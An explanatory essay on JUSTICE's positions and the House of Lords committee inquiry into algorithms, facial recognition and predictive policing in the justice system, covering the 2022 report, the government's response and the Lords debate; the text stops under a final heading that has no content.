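# JUSTICE and the House of Lords inquiry on new technologies in the justice system

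## The 2021 inquiry and JUSTICE's position at the time

JUSTICE is a British law reform and human rights charity with no party allegiance. It is the UK section of the International Commission of Jurists, a worldwide body of judges and lawyers. Much of its work consists of reports by working parties of practitioners on how courts, tribunals and the police could treat people more fairly. In 2021 and early 2022, the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee investigated the use of algorithmic tools in policing and criminal justice in England and Wales. These tools are software that sorts, scores, matches or predicts from data to inform a decision about a person or a place. The committee published its findings in March 2022 as *Technology rules? The advent of new technologies in the justice system*.

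JUSTICE and the committee shared many concerns, and two of the committee's members held positions in the charity. It is surprisingly hard to establish what JUSTICE itself thought about police algorithms in 2021, because its statements from that year deal with automation across government and with one notorious police database, and contain very little about policing software itself.

### The inquiry

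The committee was new in 2021, and this was its first major inquiry. The Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Hamwee chaired the committee. Members chose the subject in May and held a scoping session on 22 June, where they asked three academics what technologies the police were using, and none could say. Carole McCartney, a professor of law at Northumbria University, doubted that anyone could give a comprehensive answer, according to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) for that day. Hamwee replied that this was why the committee had started the inquiry.

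A month later, on 22 July, the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee invited the public to write in by 5 September. Its main questions, listed in *Call for evidence launched on new technologies in law enforcement* (2021), included what these technologies should aim to achieve and when it is acceptable to use them. The committee also asked whether advanced algorithms give reliable results, and whether the officers, judges, lawyers and members of the public who deal with them understand how they work. It wanted to know who should monitor the technologies and answer for them, and how the public can find out how forces buy the tools, use them and interpret their results.

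The inquiry had a wide remit. "Application of the law" covered detection, the prediction of future offences, punishment and rehabilitation, according to *New technologies in law enforcement* (2021), a notice from the Society for Computers and Law. But Hamwee told the Lords the following year that the committee had looked largely at policing "because that was where the evidence led us", according to *Technology Rules* (2022), Hansard's official record of the debate.

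The committee sent its call to more than 300 potentially interested parties. It received 55 written submissions and heard 20 witnesses, according to the section of its report headed *The inquiry and the Committee's work*. The witnesses appeared over seven sessions, the last on 12 January 2022 with the policing minister, Kit Malthouse.

### The tools

Witnesses spent part of the early sessions explaining basic terms to the members. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) for 20 July, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge described an algorithm as a recipe, a very detailed list of instructions for a machine to follow. In machine learning, programmers instead show the machine many examples, such as photographs with names attached, until it can put the right name to a new photograph. The result is a long list of numbers that nobody can read as reasons, and it can fail on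 an image that looks ordinary to a person. "Terrified" was how Baroness Hallett, a former judge, described herself.

Predictive policing means using past data to estimate where crime will occur or who will commit it. Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics at Birmingham, thought that British forces first used such systems in 2004 or 2005, to forecast burglaries. The best-known objection is that the forecasts are self-reinforcing, and Hamwee later gave the Lords an example. Police see that an estate has had a lot of crime and send more officers there. The officers detect more offences than they would in an area with fewer patrols. The estate's recorded crime rate rises, so the next forecast identifies the same estate again.

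Delacroix traced the problem to the data. Most crimes never come to police attention, so developers often use arrests as a stand-in for crime, but arrest records describe what the police did. If officers have arrested black people out of proportion to their offending, a tool trained on those arrests will repeat the pattern. Delacroix thought burglary forecasts might be less of a problem, but told the committee that a tool meant to predict "future crime" in general would not work at all. Charles Raab of the University of Edinburgh cautioned that little systematic research supported either the claims for these tools or the claims of injustice.

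Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers to a match. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police had used it. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, said the Metropolitan Police had obtained eleven true matches in four or five years, and that 93% of its matches had been false. Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, said the force had scanned 500,000 faces in eleven trials and made nine or ten arrests. Both accounts are in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) for 12 October.

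These figures need some care, partly because Carlo wanted a ban and Yeung wanted at least very strict regulation. The 93% false rate is also a share of alerts, not of faces scanned. With eleven true matches, it implies roughly 150 false alerts among 500,000 faces, or about one for every 3,400 people scanned. Software that seldom misidentifies any one face can still be wrong in most of its alerts, because very few of the people scanned are on the list.

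Yeung's complaint about method is harder to answer, because the London trials used real suspects and nobody knows how many of them walked past unnoticed. Police in France and Germany had tested the technology on volunteers, so they knew who should have set off an alert. Carlo told the committee that the watchlist for one London deployment, on Remembrance Sunday, consisted essentially of people with mental health problems whom the police did not suspect of any crime.

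Risk scoring sorts people by what data suggest they will do. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, told the inquiry that one police force had used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool since 2017 to categorise offenders by their risk of committing a crime in the next two years. The inquiry heard more about a simpler tool in prisons, a digital system for deciding how secure a prison each new prisoner needs, which the Ministry of Justice began to pilot in May 2019. The system fills in a form from the prison database, a prison officer adds anything missing, and an algorithm proposes a security category that the officer can accept or reject. In the pilot, 10% of black and minority ethnic prisoners started in Category B, the second most secure, against 7% of white British prisoners. These details come from *Written evidence (NTL0046)* by the Public Law Project,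 a legal charity that had obtained government documents through freedom of information requests.

The two groups may have differed in their offences or sentences, so the gap does not prove that the algorithm was biased. It still matters because, for some prisoners, the category affects how soon they can hope for release. Yet Peter Dawson, director of the Prison Reform Trust, presented the system to the committee partly as an example of good practice. The old process was done on paper inside each prison, and outsiders could hardly examine it, whereas the digital system had at least produced figures that people could debate.

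The officer's power to reject the proposed category is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The Public Law Project warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust computer output too readily, which can lead officials to approve it without real review.

### The Bridges judgment

The Court of Appeal had ruled on one of these technologies, live facial recognition, before the inquiry opened. Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of it in Cardiff and lost in the High Court. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*.

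The first concerned privacy. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", and the judges held that the existing rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court also found the force's data protection impact assessment, which was supposed to work out the risks to people's rights, deficient because of the same error.

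The remaining ground was the public sector equality duty, which obliges public bodies to have due regard to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality. The High Court had heard evidence that facial recognition can be less accurate for women and people from ethnic minorities when the training data contain too few of their faces. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had not "done all that they reasonably could" to meet the duty, a passage the Public Law Project quoted to the committee. The force had never checked for itself whether its software was biased. The Public Law Project drew the general lesson that a public body must satisfy itself that a tool does not discriminate, and cannot simply take the supplier's word.

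The judgment required police forces to write clearer rules and test their software, but it did not ban the technology. People who followed the subject closely disagreed about how far it went. Hallett recalled the court saying that the force's use had not been disproportionate, while Carlo understood that it had made no judgment on the point. Hallett was right, because the court rejected Bridges's argument that the use was disproportionate. Carlo believed that scanning crowds was wrong in principle, but the court did not rule that it was.

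McCartney told the committee that leaving such questions to judges was "a ridiculous way to do things". Forces introduce a technology, it becomes controversial, and somebody then has to go to court, which is slow and damages public trust.

### What JUSTICE said in 2021

At the first session, Baroness Chakrabarti, a former director of the civil liberties group Liberty, declared that she sat on JUSTICE's council, and Baroness Kennedy of The Shaws declared that she was its president. Committee members routinely make such declarations, and neither peer was there to speak for the charity.

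JUSTICE gave no oral evidence to the inquiry. The transcripts and the committee's *Upcoming events* page together list 20 witnesses, none of them from JUSTICE. Searches of Parliament's website and JUSTICE's own found no written evidence from it either, but whether it sent any is unconfirmed. Its position at the time therefore has to be drawn from what it published for other purposes.

In *Tackling Racial Injustice* (February 2021), the earlier of two relevant documents, a JUSTICE working party led by the solicitor Sandra Paul examined racial disparities in how the youth justice system treats children. Children from ethnic minorities made up 18% of 10- to 17-year-olds but 51% of those in custody, and the working party made 45 recommendations for narrowing the gap. One was to abolish the Gangs Violence Matrix (usually called the Gangs Matrix), a Metropolitan Police database that graded suspected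 gang members by the risk they posed.

The Matrix already had a poor reputation. McCartney told the committee that Amnesty International and other groups had complained that the police should not have been collecting the data and were not protecting it properly. A regulator had taken action over the Matrix. Kingsley Napley (2022), the law firm where Paul is a partner, recounted that the Mayor of London ordered a review after concerns that the Matrix included people who posed little or no risk. The firm added that, according to press reports, the review led to the removal of about a thousand young black men's names.

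JUSTICE's own reasons, according to its summary of the report, were that the Matrix "indiscriminately includes thousands" of children and young adults from ethnic minorities and threatened their access to education and jobs. The summary does not mention algorithms.

The committee saw the Matrix as part of its subject. In the *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) for 7 September, Colin Gavaghan, a law professor in New Zealand, described a tool used there that rates young people's risk of reoffending as high, medium or low, based on factors such as their schooling and their parents' offending history. Hamwee called the Matrix London's equivalent. JUSTICE had taken a firm position on this one system before the inquiry began. It wanted the police to stop using the Matrix altogether and did not suggest that better rules would be enough.

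JUSTICE did not object to police technology in general. The same report called for officers to switch on their body-worn cameras before every stop and search, and JUSTICE returned to the point that summer. Official guidance let individual officers decide whether to record, and some had allegedly kept their cameras off for all or part of an incident. JUSTICE wanted recording to be compulsory, and wanted officers to explain any gap to the panels of local residents who review stops and searches.

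That later statement is in JUSTICE's *Law Commission Consultation on 14th Programme of Law Reform* (2021), its main text on automated decisions that year. The Law Commission, the statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales, was choosing its next projects, and one candidate was the use of automation by public bodies. JUSTICE supported the project in its reply, which it signed on 2 August, while the Lords committee's call for evidence was still open. JUSTICE had been scoping similar work and had just examined automation in the benefits system.

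JUSTICE saw "nothing inherently wrong with automation", but was concerned that nobody can judge the effects of a system, or hold a public body to account for it, without knowing that the system exists and how it works. The law did little to make this information public. The UK General Data Protection Regulation gives people extra information and protection when a decision is *solely* automated. If an official takes the final step, those protections do not apply, however much the software has shaped the result. The Department for Work and Pensions could therefore insist that it made no automated decisions while spending £8 million a year on what it called an "Intelligent Automation Garage", about which the public knew very little. Freedom of information requests were of limited help because authorities could refuse, on commercial grounds, to disclose details of programs written by private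 companies.

JUSTICE did not apply this argument to the police, but it easily extends to them. Police forces and prisons handle data under a separate part of the law, which also depends on whether a decision is based solely on automated processing. A prison officer can reject the proposed security category, and a constable decides whether to stop the person the camera has picked out, so neither decision counts as solely automated.

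JUSTICE observed that bias can enter through programming or training data. People can challenge discriminatory results under the Equality Act 2010. JUSTICE wanted the Law Commission to examine the limits of that Act and consider how the law could prevent the discrimination. This would be a considerable shift, since a legal challenge normally comes after somebody has suffered the harm.

JUSTICE was also worried about what happens when somebody does sue. The claimant may need an expert to make sense of the algorithm and its training data, but lack the money or time. With some machine learning systems, even the programmers may be unable to explain a decision. Judges may themselves trust the computer too much, and a public body may argue that the error was beyond its control. JUSTICE had in mind a recent case about Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions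 accepted that the benefit dealt badly with people whose payday varied from month to month, but argued that the computer system could not be changed. The Department lost in the Court of Appeal in 2020, and afterwards said it was releasing a function to detect such cases automatically.

The Law Commission had separately raised the issue of computer evidence in court after the scandal over Horizon, the accounting system whose faulty figures the Post Office had used to prosecute the people who ran its branches. JUSTICE thought that presumptions about the accuracy of such evidence needed investigation, and that any project on automated decisions should cover them. This is probably the part of its response closest to criminal justice, because computer evidence had helped to convict people in the Horizon cases.

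JUSTICE strongly supported a parallel project on sharing more of the data held by public bodies, provided that the people concerned could trust how officials used their information. It gave the example of "street triage", in which police and health services exchange information so that officers can tell whether a suspect is vulnerable before deciding whether to arrest them.

The response is detailed, but it mostly lists problems. JUSTICE says in the response that its recommendations "stand a reasonable chance of implementation in the existing financial climate", but on automation its only recommendation so far was a review of the whole legal framework. It did not call for a regulator, a public register of tools or any testing before use, and it did not mention predictive policing or facial recognition. On law enforcement it noted only that other organisations were already working on the subject,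 and named two of them, Liberty and Big Brother Watch, in a footnote.

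## The committee's recommendations of March 2022 compared with JUSTICE's position

The committee published *Technology rules?* on 30 March 2022. It recommended a compulsory register of algorithms, a duty on the police to be open about their technology, a national body to test tools before forces use them, a new statute, and training for the people who use the tools. No document found so far shows JUSTICE asking for any of these by that date. But JUSTICE had complained about most of the problems the recommendations addressed, and its request for a review of the law on automated decisions was fairly close to the committee's call for a new statute.

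### What the committee found

The committee's members began with a few technologies in mind, mainly predictive policing, facial recognition and the algorithms that sort visa applications. They ended up with a much longer list, which the report sets out under the heading *The rapid deployment of new technologies*. It included machine learning that the Serious Fraud Office used to pre-screen documents, a "bot" that ran checks on vetting enquiries for police in the east of England, and a Home Office algorithm that flagged possible sham marriages. Public Law Project had told the committee that the Home Office tool sorted couples into red and green by undisclosed criteria. It gave a red light to between 20% and 25% of couples of Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian and Albanian nationality, a higher rate than for any other nationality.

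The committee accepted that such tools could prevent crime and save time, but it complained about how they were controlled. In a news release reprinted in WiredGov's *Technology used in the justice system is outpacing scrutiny and regulation*, it described "a new Wild West" in which neither the law nor public awareness had kept up with the technology. More than 30 public bodies, initiatives and programmes had a role in governing the technology, according to UK Parliament's *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights* (2022), and the committee could not work out who was responsible for what.

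The committee had also heard about dubious selling practices and untested claims. Big Brother Watch's *Written evidence (NTL0037)* gave the example of PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where and when crimes will happen. Kent Police used it for five years and dropped it in 2018, when a superintendent said it had been "challenging" to show whether it reduced crime. PredPol's contracts reportedly required customers to help promote the product.

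### The register and the duty of candour

No general rule obliged police forces or government departments to disclose which algorithms they used, but the government had published a template for doing so, the algorithmic transparency standard, in November 2021. According to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, public bodies completing the more detailed tier had to state who owned a tool, what it did and why, how it fitted into the wider decision, and what data it used. They also had to list the risks and any impact assessments.

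Public bodies could ignore the Algorithmic Transparency Standard because it encouraged disclosure without requiring it. The pilot had produced four entries when the law professor Albert Sanchez-Graells reviewed them in *Algorithmic transparency*. Officials were still deciding which tools the standard should cover. *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021), a post on the government's Data in government blog, gave priority to tools that dealt directly with the public, such as chatbots, and to certain technical tools that affected decisions.

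The committee wanted to make the standard compulsory and extend it to every advanced algorithm used in applying the law that directly or indirectly affected individuals. Bodies that failed to complete their entries would face penalties, according to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies* (2022). Hamwee later told the Lords that a mandatory standard would in effect produce the register (Hansard).

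A register's usefulness depends on what it contains. Public Law Project wanted an adequate explanation of how each system worked, and "executable versions" that outsiders could run. With a copy of the sham marriage algorithm, a researcher could enter two couples who differed only in nationality and see whether the result changed. Public bodies sometimes object that people could use such details to get round a system's rules, which is a stronger concern for a fraud check than for a prison form. The committee noted Public Law Project's suggestion. After the report came out, Public Law Project still thought the standard required too little detail.

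JUSTICE had complained to the Law Commission about the same secrecy, but it did not go on to ask for a register.

The committee's proposed duty of candour was vaguer in the report than in the announcement. On publication day, UK Parliament said the committee was calling for such a duty on the police "so that there is full transparency". According to SCL's summary, the report urged the government to consider what level of openness it should require of forces, which could mean anything from an annual list of software to disclosure in each case.

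Even a modest duty of candour would improve on freedom of information, where somebody has to ask first. Liberty (2021) told the committee that it had sent 90 requests to police forces in 2018 and learned that 14 forces had introduced predictive policing or were planning to. JUSTICE also thought such requests inadequate, but there is no record of it seeking a duty of candour about police technology. Its closest proposal, on body-worn cameras, would have made individual officers more open without disclosing anything about a force's software.

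### Certification

The committee proposed a single independent national body, established in statute and with its own budget, that would set minimum scientific standards and test each tool against them. Police forces could not introduce a tool that had not passed. After a transition period, the same rule would apply to tools already in use. Forces could still choose what to buy, but only from products with the "kitemark". According to Public Law Project's account of the report, the body would also run the transparency standard and carry out regular audits.

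The committee argued for a central body mainly because it thought individual forces lacked the money and expertise to evaluate software properly. This is convincing, given what the Bridges case had revealed about South Wales Police.

A laboratory test can settle only some of the questions, however. Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool used 34 variables to predict whether a suspect would reoffend, and the police used the prediction to help decide whom to charge and who could avoid a conviction by completing a rehabilitation programme. According to Big Brother Watch, one variable came from a marketing product that sorted households by postcode into types such as "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth". Scientists can measure how accurately the tool predicts and whether it is equally accurate for different groups, but those measurements cannot settle whether the police should consult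 a marketing profile of somebody's neighbourhood before deciding whether to charge them.

The committee also proposed that forces be required to publish an impact assessment, covering bias and the wider effects on society, each time they put a tool to a new use. Local or regional ethics committees would consider whether the use was legitimate. According to Computer Weekly, the ethics committees would have a statutory basis.

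There is no record of JUSTICE asking for a regulator or for automated systems to be tested before use. It hoped the law could prevent these systems from discriminating, but it had not chosen between ways of doing this, such as certification or a stricter equality duty.

### Legislation

The committee wanted an Act of Parliament to set out general principles, including transparency, and detailed regulations under it to set minimum standards. Ministers can amend regulations much faster than Parliament can pass a new Act, which matters when the software changes every year. The committee also asked the government to put into law the principles for artificial intelligence it had already endorsed.

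It also wanted a taskforce to clarify who is accountable when a tool fails. This was unclear at the time, so people had no satisfactory way to seek redress.

JUSTICE had supported a Law Commission review that would have covered benefits and immigration as well as policing. JUSTICE left open what the review should conclude, whereas the committee had already decided that a statute was necessary. The two requests are compatible, since Law Commission projects often end with a proposal for legislation, but JUSTICE's approach would probably have taken longer.

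### The officer and the computer

The committee insisted that humans should make the final decisions, but doubted whether they were doing so. It found "a significant and worrying body of evidence" that users often failed to engage meaningfully with the software's output. Public Law Project connected this passage with its own warning about automation bias. Officers could defer to the computer, and no rule required police forces to train them.

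Liberty gave the committee figures that help to show how much protection a human check provides. Researchers watched six Metropolitan Police trials of live facial recognition, in which the system produced 42 eligible matches. Officers judged 16 not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 had been wrongly matched and eight correctly matched.

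Officers were not accepting everything the system suggested, but nearly two thirds of the people they stopped were not the person on the watchlist. Asking someone for identification is a reasonable way to resolve a doubtful match, so this does not prove automation bias. Being stopped can still be frightening. Big Brother Watch saw four plainclothes officers surround a 14-year-old black boy in school uniform in Romford in 2019. They held his arms, took his phone and checked his fingerprints, and realised only after ten minutes that the match was wrong.

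The committee recommended compulsory training for officers, officials and people who work in the administration of justice. It asked the Home Office, working with the Ministry of Justice and the College of Policing, to commission research on how predictive algorithms affect decisions and when people are most likely to exercise real judgement. It also wanted manufacturers to build explanations into their products and to show users how certain each result is. A facial recognition alert could then come with a warning that the match was weak. Inspectors would check that users had proper training and that people could challenge the results.

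JUSTICE had identified the legal side of the same problem, although it had not asked for training or research. An official's approval, however cursory, removes the extra protections for solely automated decisions. The committee's proposals would leave that rule unchanged and try to make the approval more meaningful, whereas JUSTICE wanted the Law Commission to examine the rule itself.

### Calls for a ban

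Some campaigners wanted much more than this. Liberty argued that the state should ban facial recognition, and that there was a strong case that it could never be lawful. It cited studies of the technology's bias, but its objection did not depend on them. Liberty observed that a national database of every face would certainly help the police solve crimes, but that a democratic society would still find it unthinkable. Big Brother Watch argued that the police should not use artificial intelligence to search victims' phones, which the Metropolitan Police had been exploring. Both groups had also signed an open letter, published by Statewatch (2021), that called for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public spaces.

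None of the recommendations in SCL's summary would ban a technology. The committee asked the government to explain when it would be willing to impose a moratorium, and wanted the national body to be able to refuse certification in those circumstances. Ministers would therefore largely decide when to pause a technology.

The disagreement is about what is wrong with the technology. Testing is a sensible remedy if the problem is that it makes mistakes or treats groups differently. But if scanning a crowd of people whom nobody suspects is itself wrong, a more accurate camera does not help, and a kitemark might even make the practice look respectable.

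Searches have found no record that JUSTICE had taken a public position on banning facial recognition. JUSTICE wanted the police to abolish the Gangs Matrix, whereas the committee's proposed certification system would allow them to keep a database of that kind if it met the standards.

### A defendant who does not know

Elizabeth Joh, a law professor in California, told the committee that defendants often cannot find out which technologies the police used in their case, let alone challenge them. David Spreadborough, a forensic analyst, warned that software in CCTV systems could correct errors in a picture by artificially constructing parts of a vehicle or a person without the court knowing. Both comments appear in the committee report's discussion of fair trials.

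Suppose the police charge a man with burglary. A shop's camera recorded a blurred face, and the camera's software filled in the missing detail. The police ran the image through facial recognition, which returned the man's custody photograph as a possible match. An officer compared the two pictures and decided they showed the same man. The case papers record only that the officer identified him from CCTV.

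With a compulsory register, the man's solicitor could find out that the force uses facial recognition, who supplies the software and what its known risks are, and would then know what to ask. But the register would not record individual cases, so it would not show that the software had produced this man's name.

A duty of candour would require the force to tell the defence about the match without being asked, if the duty applied to individual investigations. If it required only general openness, the solicitor would learn little more than the register already showed. The duty is probably the most important of the proposals for this defendant, but the committee left the government to decide how far it should extend. The committee separately favoured precise documentation and expert evaluation wherever an algorithm might have altered evidence, which should reveal the reconstructed face.

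Certification would have tested the matching software before the force used it, perhaps on blurred images as well as clear ones, and might have kept a bad product from reaching the police. But certified software can still misidentify a particular man, and a prosecutor could cite the kitemark as a reason to believe the match. JUSTICE's concern about presuming that computers are accurate is quite relevant here, and Hamwee mentioned the Post Office managers when the report came out.

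Legislation would give the defence a rule to rely on in court. The rule's value would depend on the regulations and on whether a judge could exclude evidence that the police obtained in breach of them. Training would have its effect earlier. An officer who knew how often such matches fail, and whose screen showed low certainty, might have looked for other evidence before making an arrest.

None of this would solve the problem JUSTICE had raised about the cost of experts, because the recommendations SCL listed include no money for this man to hire one.

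### Whether JUSTICE influenced the report

Agreement between JUSTICE and the committee is weak evidence of influence, because many other organisations put the same views to the committee directly. Public Law Project provides an example of better evidence. In September 2021, it told the committee that there "may be value in a public register of high risk" systems, and that a register's usefulness would depend on how much bodies had to disclose and how broadly the law defined high risk. It also proposed defining accountability to mean that somebody is responsible, has to give reasons and can face sanctions.

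The committee then cited Public Law Project's evidence that opacity was a "major challenge", repeated the definition of accountability and noted the idea of executable versions. Public Law Project drew attention to these citations itself and had an obvious interest in doing so, but the quoted words match its evidence. Similarly, Horizon Digital Economy's *Submission of research evidence features in House of Lords Report* identified the paragraph, on the European Union's proposed regulation of artificial intelligence, in which the committee had used evidence from four researchers.

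Even so, it is difficult to say who prompted a particular recommendation. Public Law Project had taken its definition of accountability from a paper by Michele Loi and Matthias Spielkamp, and it mentioned the register when recommending that Britain explore options like those in the European proposal. Two months later the government published its transparency standard, which the committee could then recommend making compulsory. The charity clearly influenced the committee's reasoning and some of its wording, but the register might have appeared without it.

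The committee did not always accept the remedies proposed by witnesses it cited. It cited Liberty on Durham's risk tool and on how predictive policing entrenches discrimination, but did not recommend the ban on facial recognition that Liberty wanted.

The committee's footnotes on the tools in use, their benefits, and fair trials and equality cite campaign groups, police forces, companies and individual academics, but not JUSTICE. Whether JUSTICE appears elsewhere in the report is unconfirmed. JUSTICE had told the Law Commission that judges may defer to a computer. The committee's discussion of fair trials includes the same point, but cites Kyriakos Kotsoglou, who had warned that judges could become "the long arm of the algorithm". The Bar Council, which represents barristers, also gave evidence, so the committee could hear from lawyers without JUSTICE.

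JUSTICE's ideas could have reached the committee indirectly. Public Law Project had answered the same Law Commission consultation and referred the committee to its own response. Kennedy and Chakrabarti may also have raised JUSTICE's concerns in private discussions of the draft, though no public record shows that they did. Chakrabarti had once run Liberty, so it would be hard to tell whether her ideas came from there or from JUSTICE.

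## The government's response and the Lords debate of 2022

The government published its *Government Response to the Report "Technology rules?"* (2022) on 23 June and rejected most of the committee's recommendations. It agreed that humans should make the important decisions in the justice system and that the police should be open about their technology, but it did not want a new law or regulator. Kit Malthouse, the policing minister, had made many of the same arguments to the committee in January.

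### Malthouse's evidence

Malthouse told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that the government's enthusiasm for police technology was "enormous" (transcript, *New technologies and the application of the law*, 2022). He did not want to stop chief constables from trying software their forces were interested in. He thought Parliament should set broad principles and let the police experiment, and that guidance and certification could follow once a technology had matured. He expected some purchases to fail and thought forces had to be free to make those mistakes.

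He used speed cameras as one of his models. When they first appeared, drivers brought experts to court to dispute the cameras' calibration and the position of the white lines on the road, but over time the public accepted them. However, a driver accused of speeding knows about the camera, whereas a defendant may never learn that the police used an algorithm.

Malthouse agreed that the oversight bodies were "a bush, not a tree", and that some forces were much better than others at judging what they were buying. Greater Manchester Police had bought a computer system that became "a terrible problem and a headache for them". When Chakrabarti asked whether the law should require transparency, Malthouse said he was "not saying no".

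Malthouse was less worried about evaluation. In Operation Orochi, police in London used phone data to link drug dealers to their disposable phones. He said that about nine in ten of the dealers pleaded guilty, often on the phone evidence alone, and that he did not need an academic evaluation to prove that this worked. Guilty pleas are decent evidence that the police matched the phones to the right people, but they cannot show whether a tool correctly predicts who will commit a crime. Malthouse was interested in predictive tools too. He imagined Lancashire Police analysing its data to predict who was likely to be a murderer. The force "would not necessarily notify me about it", he said, but it would tell its police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees it.

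### The response

Computer Weekly's *Government rejects Lords police tech inquiry recommendations* quoted much of the response, and peers read out other parts in the debate that Hansard records. Together with the minister's speech in that debate, they give these answers to the main recommendations:

| Recommendation | Answer | What the government preferred |
|---|---|---|
| A national body to certify tools before use | Refused | Existing regulators and the police's own scientific adviser |
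| Moratoriums | Refused | Leaving forces to try new equipment |
| A new Act with detailed regulations | Refused | Existing data protection, human rights and equality law |
| A compulsory transparency standard and register | Refused | Voluntary use of the standard |
| A duty of candour | Refused | Encouraging forces to be open |
| Statutory ethics committees | Refused | Voluntary local groups |
| Central guidance on accountability | Refused for policing | Police and crime commissioners |
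| Compulsory training | Refused | Leaving it to the College of Policing and the Judicial College |
| Simpler oversight | Partly accepted | Merging some existing roles |
| Research on predictive algorithms | Accepted in general terms | Longer-term work with the justice system |
| Human beings to make the final decisions | Accepted | No change in the law |

The government asked the committee to take "a long-term perspective", arguing that fingerprints and DNA had once been controversial too and that almost everyone now accepts them. It said that criminals adopt any technology that helps them, so the police need to try new tools quickly, and it believed opinion polls showed strong support for this. Computing's *Government rejects Lords proposals on police facial recognition* reported one of the government's examples, that South Wales Police saved an estimated £230,000 a year by using facial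 recognition on recorded images.

The comparison with DNA is only partly fair, because the government did not leave forensic science to individual police forces. It had recently given the Forensic Science Regulator statutory powers, roughly the arrangement the committee wanted for algorithms.

The government also cited the Child Abuse Image Database, which had cut the time needed to review a case with 10,000 images from up to three days to an hour. Baroness Sanderson of Welton, a Conservative member of the committee, had worked at the Home Office when it introduced the database and agreed that it was "game-changing". But she objected to 43 forces each buying whatever they liked, whereas the Home Office had helped to develop the database, piloted it and then supplied it to every force. If anything, the database shows the advantages of doing things centrally.

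In *Letter dated 6 July 2022 from Baroness Hamwee*, Hamwee (2022) told the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, that the committee was "disheartened" by the government's response. She wrote that the government seemed more satisfied with the current position than the evidence justified, and hoped that the minister who answered the Lords debate would not simply repeat the formal response. Lord Sharpe of Epsom answered for the government when peers held the debate in Grand Committee on 28 November.

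### Certification

The government accepted that certification "can work in some contexts", but said it could also "create false confidence and be prohibitively costly". Sharpe explained that a certificate shows that a product passed a test, but whether the police should use the product depends on the particular operation. A force might rely on the certificate instead of thinking this through. Suppliers might also learn how to get a bad product through the test.

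Hamwee had dealt with part of this in her opening speech. Under the committee's scheme, the police would still have to decide whether each deployment was necessary and proportionate, so the certificate would not replace their judgement. This answers the legal point, but a kitemark could still make automation bias worse. Hamwee also passed on a warning from a recent workshop about the report, where someone had brought up thalidomide, the drug that caused birth defects. If the test is poor, the manufacturer can defend itself against the people its product harmed by pointing out that the product passed.

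Even so, the government did not apply its argument consistently. Malthouse had told the committee that he was regularly asked to certify new speed cameras. Sharpe himself reassured peers about racial bias by citing the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which he said had found "almost indetectable bias" in the facial recognition algorithm used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. He was relying on the kind of laboratory results that the government considered dangerous in the hands of the police.

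The National Physical Laboratory later found potential bias in the algorithm that police use to search faces on the Police National Database, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. This may not be the algorithm Sharpe was defending, but the finding shows why independent testing is useful.

Nobody in the debate said how much certification would cost, though Sanderson accepted that the committee's proposals would cost money. Computer Weekly reported that Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, had told the inquiry that thorough scrutiny needed "a level of resource that we simply do not have". Having one body test a product once should be cheaper than having 43 forces each test it properly, but it would cost more than not testing it at all, which may be the realistic alternative for many forces.

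Malthouse's point about timing was better, and the peers did not really answer it. If forces cannot use a tool until it has a certificate, they will struggle to run the early trials that show whether it works. Sharpe said the police had learned from their facial recognition pilots in this way. Lord Hunt of Wirral, another Conservative on the committee, spoke of testing algorithms in a "sandbox", or controlled setting, which would help, but the certification rule in SCL's summary of the report has no exception for trials.

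The government also objected that moratoriums and ministerial approval would delay new equipment. Malthouse had imagined police forces asking him for permission every day. The burden on ministers is a weak objection, because the committee wanted an independent body to do most of this work. However, an understaffed body could cause the same delays.

Baroness Primarolo, a Labour member of the committee, asked why policing could not have something like NICE, which assesses medicines for the health service. Sharpe said only that the government would learn from sectors such as healthcare.

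### Compulsory transparency

According to a summary read out by Baroness Ludford, a Liberal Democrat, the government refused a statutory duty because it could limit the police's efforts to whatever the statute listed. Sharpe added that such a duty might become "a tick-box exercise", and that there was no point in publishing information people could not understand. But he said transparency was "not optional".

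The government had a point about incentives, because an organisation that has to fill in a form may do only that. But a statute can set a minimum and leave forces free to publish more, and the committee wanted the details in regulations that ministers could update. None of the speakers quite made this reply. Ludford called the government's reasons "remarkably weak" but did not say what was wrong with the one about incentives.

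Hamwee asked how the government would ensure transparency if it was not optional. Sharpe had said that several forces were working with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit, to see how the algorithmic transparency standard might suit them. This was voluntary, so it did not answer her question. Sanderson argued that without a central register nobody could know "who is using what, how and to whom". Malthouse's example from Lancashire rather supports her point, since even the policing minister might not hear about a tool for predicting murderers.

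Malthouse had also worried that a register would expose suppliers' proprietary technology, but he thought a defendant's right to have an expert test the evidence in court should override commercial secrecy. This was a real concession, although it only helps defendants who know there is something to test.

### Training

The government said it could not make police officers and judges take training, because the College of Policing and the Judicial College were responsible for it. This is a good argument in the case of judges, since ministers should be wary of telling them what to learn, especially about evidence that the state uses to prosecute people. Nobody in the debate explained how to solve this problem.

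The argument is much weaker for the police. Sanderson was shocked that officers did not have to be trained before using these tools, and quoted a comparison from the workshop with driving, where the car needs an MOT (the annual safety test) and the driver needs a licence. Sharpe replied that the College's guidance on live facial recognition already required chief officers to provide training on the technology's capabilities and how to respond to an alert. That is a fair answer for live facial recognition, but it also suggests that the College could require training for other technologies, and the government could have asked it to.

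### Chief constables and their overseers

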